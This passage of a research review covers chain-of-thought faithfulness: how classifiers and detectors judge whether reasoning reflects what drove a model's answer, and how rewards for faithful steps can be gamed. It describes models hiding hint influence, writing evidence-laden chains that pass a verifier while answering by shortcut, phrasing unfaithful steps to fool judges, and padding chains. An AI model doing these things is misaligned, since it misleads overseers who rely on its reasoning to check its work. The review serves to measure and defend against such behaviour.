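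These rates depend heavily on how the chains are classified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A keyword search found that the chain acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases, a combination of keywords and language-model judges in 82.6%, and a separate judge in 69.7%. The separate judge was stricter because it required the chain to treat the hint as a real part of the reasoning. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 points. Rates from studies with different classifiers, such as 39% in 2025 and 89.9% in 2026, are therefore weak evidence of whether models have become more open.

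Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes a chain unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a user suggests that Paramore is older than The Shins, which leads the model to misremember The Shins' date as 2010. The model then compares the dates and answers no. The chain omits the cause of the mistake but correctly shows how the mistake led to the answer. In Jia and colleagues' terms, the chain is necessary but incomplete.

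An entailment check would catch this error if the source gives 1996. But if the user had suggested the correct answer, the model could copy both dates from the source, base its answer on the user's suggestion instead, and still pass every check on the text.

### Judging a single chain

Most of these studies report how often a model's chains are unfaithful, but someone reading a single answer needs to know whether that answer's chain is faithful. Shen and colleagues collected over 1,000 chains from four models, including more than 300 that experts labelled unfaithful, and used them to test 11 methods for detecting unfaithfulness in individual chains. The table averages the published F1 scores over all 16 combinations of model and subject.

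| Method | Average F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Language model judges the whole chain | 62 |
| Language model judges each step | 55 |
| Insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes | 45 |
| Ask for the answer early | 41 |
| Remove steps | 36 |
| Guess at random | 32 |

The experts labeled about a third of the chains unfaithful, so calling every chain unfaithful would score roughly 50. None of the three perturbation tests averages that high overall. Inserting a mistake did best on algebra problems, where each step depends closely on the one before, averaging 52. The other two tests had their lowest averages there, at 31 for asking early and 32 for removing steps. The whole-chain judge was weaker on Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring 42 to 55.

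The comparison favours language-model judges, however, because the experts labelled chains by signs in the text, and a judge that reads the same text can look for the same signs. If a perturbation test correctly finds that a model ignored a chain the experts saw nothing wrong with, the benchmark counts this as an error. The scores measure how well each method predicts the experts' opinion, so they don't show that reading a chain is a better way to find out what the model used.

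Experts labelled as unfaithful about 52% of the chains with wrong answers, compared with 23% of those with correct answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), which re-analysed the benchmark, found that detection based on numerical measures fails where the models' answers are wrong.

Some detectors also use the model's internal activity. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained one that tracks changes in this activity across layers and over the course of a chain. On each of two models, its balanced accuracy averaged about 74% over five datasets, compared with about 65% for the best alternative. The language-model judge they tested averaged 57.5% on Qwen3's chains. The detector receives information that the text lacks, but four of the five datasets come from Shen and colleagues' benchmark,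 so on those it learned to predict labels that people had assigned by reading the text.

### Two results for every step

Support and use are separate, so a tester needs a result for each. The table combines the two results for the band question, using invented cases in which the model's usual answer is yes. The source gives 1996 for The Shins and doesn't mention Paramore.

| | The answer depends on the step | No dependence found |
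| --- | --- | --- |
| **The source supports the step** | The model writes 1996 for The Shins and answers no when a tester changes this to 2010. The step helps to explain the answer. | The model writes 1996 but still answers yes when the date becomes 2010. The date is safe to quote, but it doesn't explain the answer. |
| **The source doesn't support the step** | The model writes 2004 for Paramore from memory and answers no when this becomes 1990. The answer needs another source before anyone accepts it. | The model guesses 2002 for Paramore and still answers yes when this becomes 1990. The claim should go, and the reason for the answer is still unknown. |

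The heading of the last column is cautious because the model may have had another way to reach the answer. A step that the source supports but the answer doesn't depend on is the most misleading case for someone who wants to know why a model gave its answer, because it reads like a good explanation. An unsupported step that the answer depends on is worse for someone who only wants to avoid false statements.

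Pham and colleagues' question about the airport nearest a footballer's club shows how to fill in the table. The model states that the club is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and answers Stockholm Arlanda. Nobody has run the second test on this chain, but it could go as follows:

1. Check the original step against the documents. Annotators found no support for the statement about Bromma, so it belongs in the lower row.

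2. Write a false version and decide in advance what answer it implies. If Bromma were a district of Malmö, the answer should be Malmö's airport. In the published excerpts, Arlanda is the only airport, so the tester should add a passage about Malmö's airport to every version. Otherwise the model has nothing to switch to.

3. Look for other routes to the same answer. One document calls another team a "Stockholm rival" of the club, which suggests that both are in Stockholm. The tester can change the step alone, the document alone, and then both. If only the combined change alters the answer, the model could use either route.

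4. Run each version many times, and do the same with a harmless paraphrase. If 17 of 20 runs with the false step give Malmö's airport and 1 of 20 runs with the paraphrase does, the difference is 80 points and the answer clearly depends on the step.

5. If the counts are 2 and 1, record "no dependence found". With so few runs, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 16 points, so a weak dependence is still possible.

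The entailment check has to use the original step, because the false version is meant to fail. Both tests also have to use the same chain from the same model, because a perturbation result for a model's chains in general doesn't show which column a particular step belongs in.

### Training a model to pass the check

Developers can use a checker's verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several chains per question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This makes unused reasoning a more serious problem, because the model may learn to write chains that pass the checker without changing how it reasons.

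*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier that decides whether the necessary evidence supports each step. If a chain scores above its group's average, training reinforces only the steps that pass. If it scores below average, training discourages only the steps that fail, so a sound step isn't penalised for a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. Two methods that rewarded only the outcome produced no meaningful increase.

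FaithRL also discourages guessing. A correct answer earns $y_0$, an unnecessary "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $x_0$, where $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the model's rates of correct and wrong answers before training. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is correct, answering pays on average only when

$$p\,y_0 > (1-p)\,x_0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}.$$

With Qwen's rates on MuSiQue (59.2% correct and 16.3% wrong), the threshold is about 78%. The new reward explains most of the drop in wrong answers, which made up 14.4% of answers after ordinary training, 12.0% with the step check added, 8.8% with the new reward added and 7.3% with both. The step check mattered more for keeping correct answers, which rose from 79.8% with the new reward alone to 82.4% with both.

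Gui and colleagues define their objective in terms of the knowledge a chain uses, but a verifier that reads the text can identify only the knowledge the chain mentions. If a model picks an answer by a shortcut and then copies the relevant evidence into its chain, the verifier gives it the same credit as a model that reasoned from the evidence. The rise to 82.5% is therefore good evidence of better context faithfulness, but it does not establish process faithfulness.

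Pham and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GRACE. They trained three Qwen3 models, first with a reward for the answer alone and then with an added reward for the share of steps that a checker accepted. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the share of faithful steps in the resulting chains. Each cell gives the Qwen3.5-27B score, followed by the Gemma score.

| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
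| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

The step reward raised both judges' scores at every model size, and answers also improved. On the Wikipedia questions, the 8B model's answer score was 63.5 with the step reward and 60.2 without it. This improvement doesn't depend on the judges, because the researchers compared the answers with an answer key.

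The faithfulness scores are less reliable. The checker that supplied the reward was trained on labels from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, which mostly agreed, and models from the same two families then scored the results. Qwen3.5-27B helped with both the labelling and the scoring. If these models make the same errors, the checker probably learned them, and training could exploit them in ways that raise the final scores without improving faithfulness. Gemma's agreement with Qwen is only weak evidence that the scores are right, because Gemma also helped label the training data.

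The smaller gains could arise if training made the judges miss slightly more unfaithful steps. Suppose a quarter of the steps are unfaithful and the judge misses 20% of them. If training teaches the model to phrase such steps more convincingly, so that the judge misses 30%, the faithfulness score rises by 2.5 points without any step becoming more faithful. The 8B model gained 3.0 and 2.3 points over training on the answer alone. The 1.7B model's gains of 11.0 and 9.3 points are harder to explain this way. People who don't know which training a model received could determine whether its steps became more faithful by labelling a sample of chains.

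Rewarding a model for the share of accepted steps also encourages padding. A chain with one good step and one bad one scores 0.5, and adding three sentences copied from the source raises this to 0.8. Judges can also overlook omissions. Mittal and Arike's judges gave fairly high marks for completeness even when most of the middle steps were missing. They warn that when developers use a judge to select or reward chains, unfaithfulness that the judge fails to detect can spread to other systems.

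Basu and Chakraborty propose encouraging models to depend on their reasoning by rewarding them for changing their answer when a step is missing, but this would also penalise a model for sensibly working the step out again. They tested this on a small model, but compared average rewards between methods that were optimising different things, and didn't measure afterwards whether the steps were necessary.

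Jia and colleagues change how training updates the model without changing the reward, for example by blocking the direct path from the prompt to the answer during the update. They report that this made shortcuts more visible in the chains. The method requires access to the model's internals, but it does not train the model to satisfy a checker.

Whichever method developers choose, they should keep at least one perturbation test out of the reward and run it before and after training. If the share of supported steps rises but the model's dependence on them does not, the model has only learned to write better-supported text.
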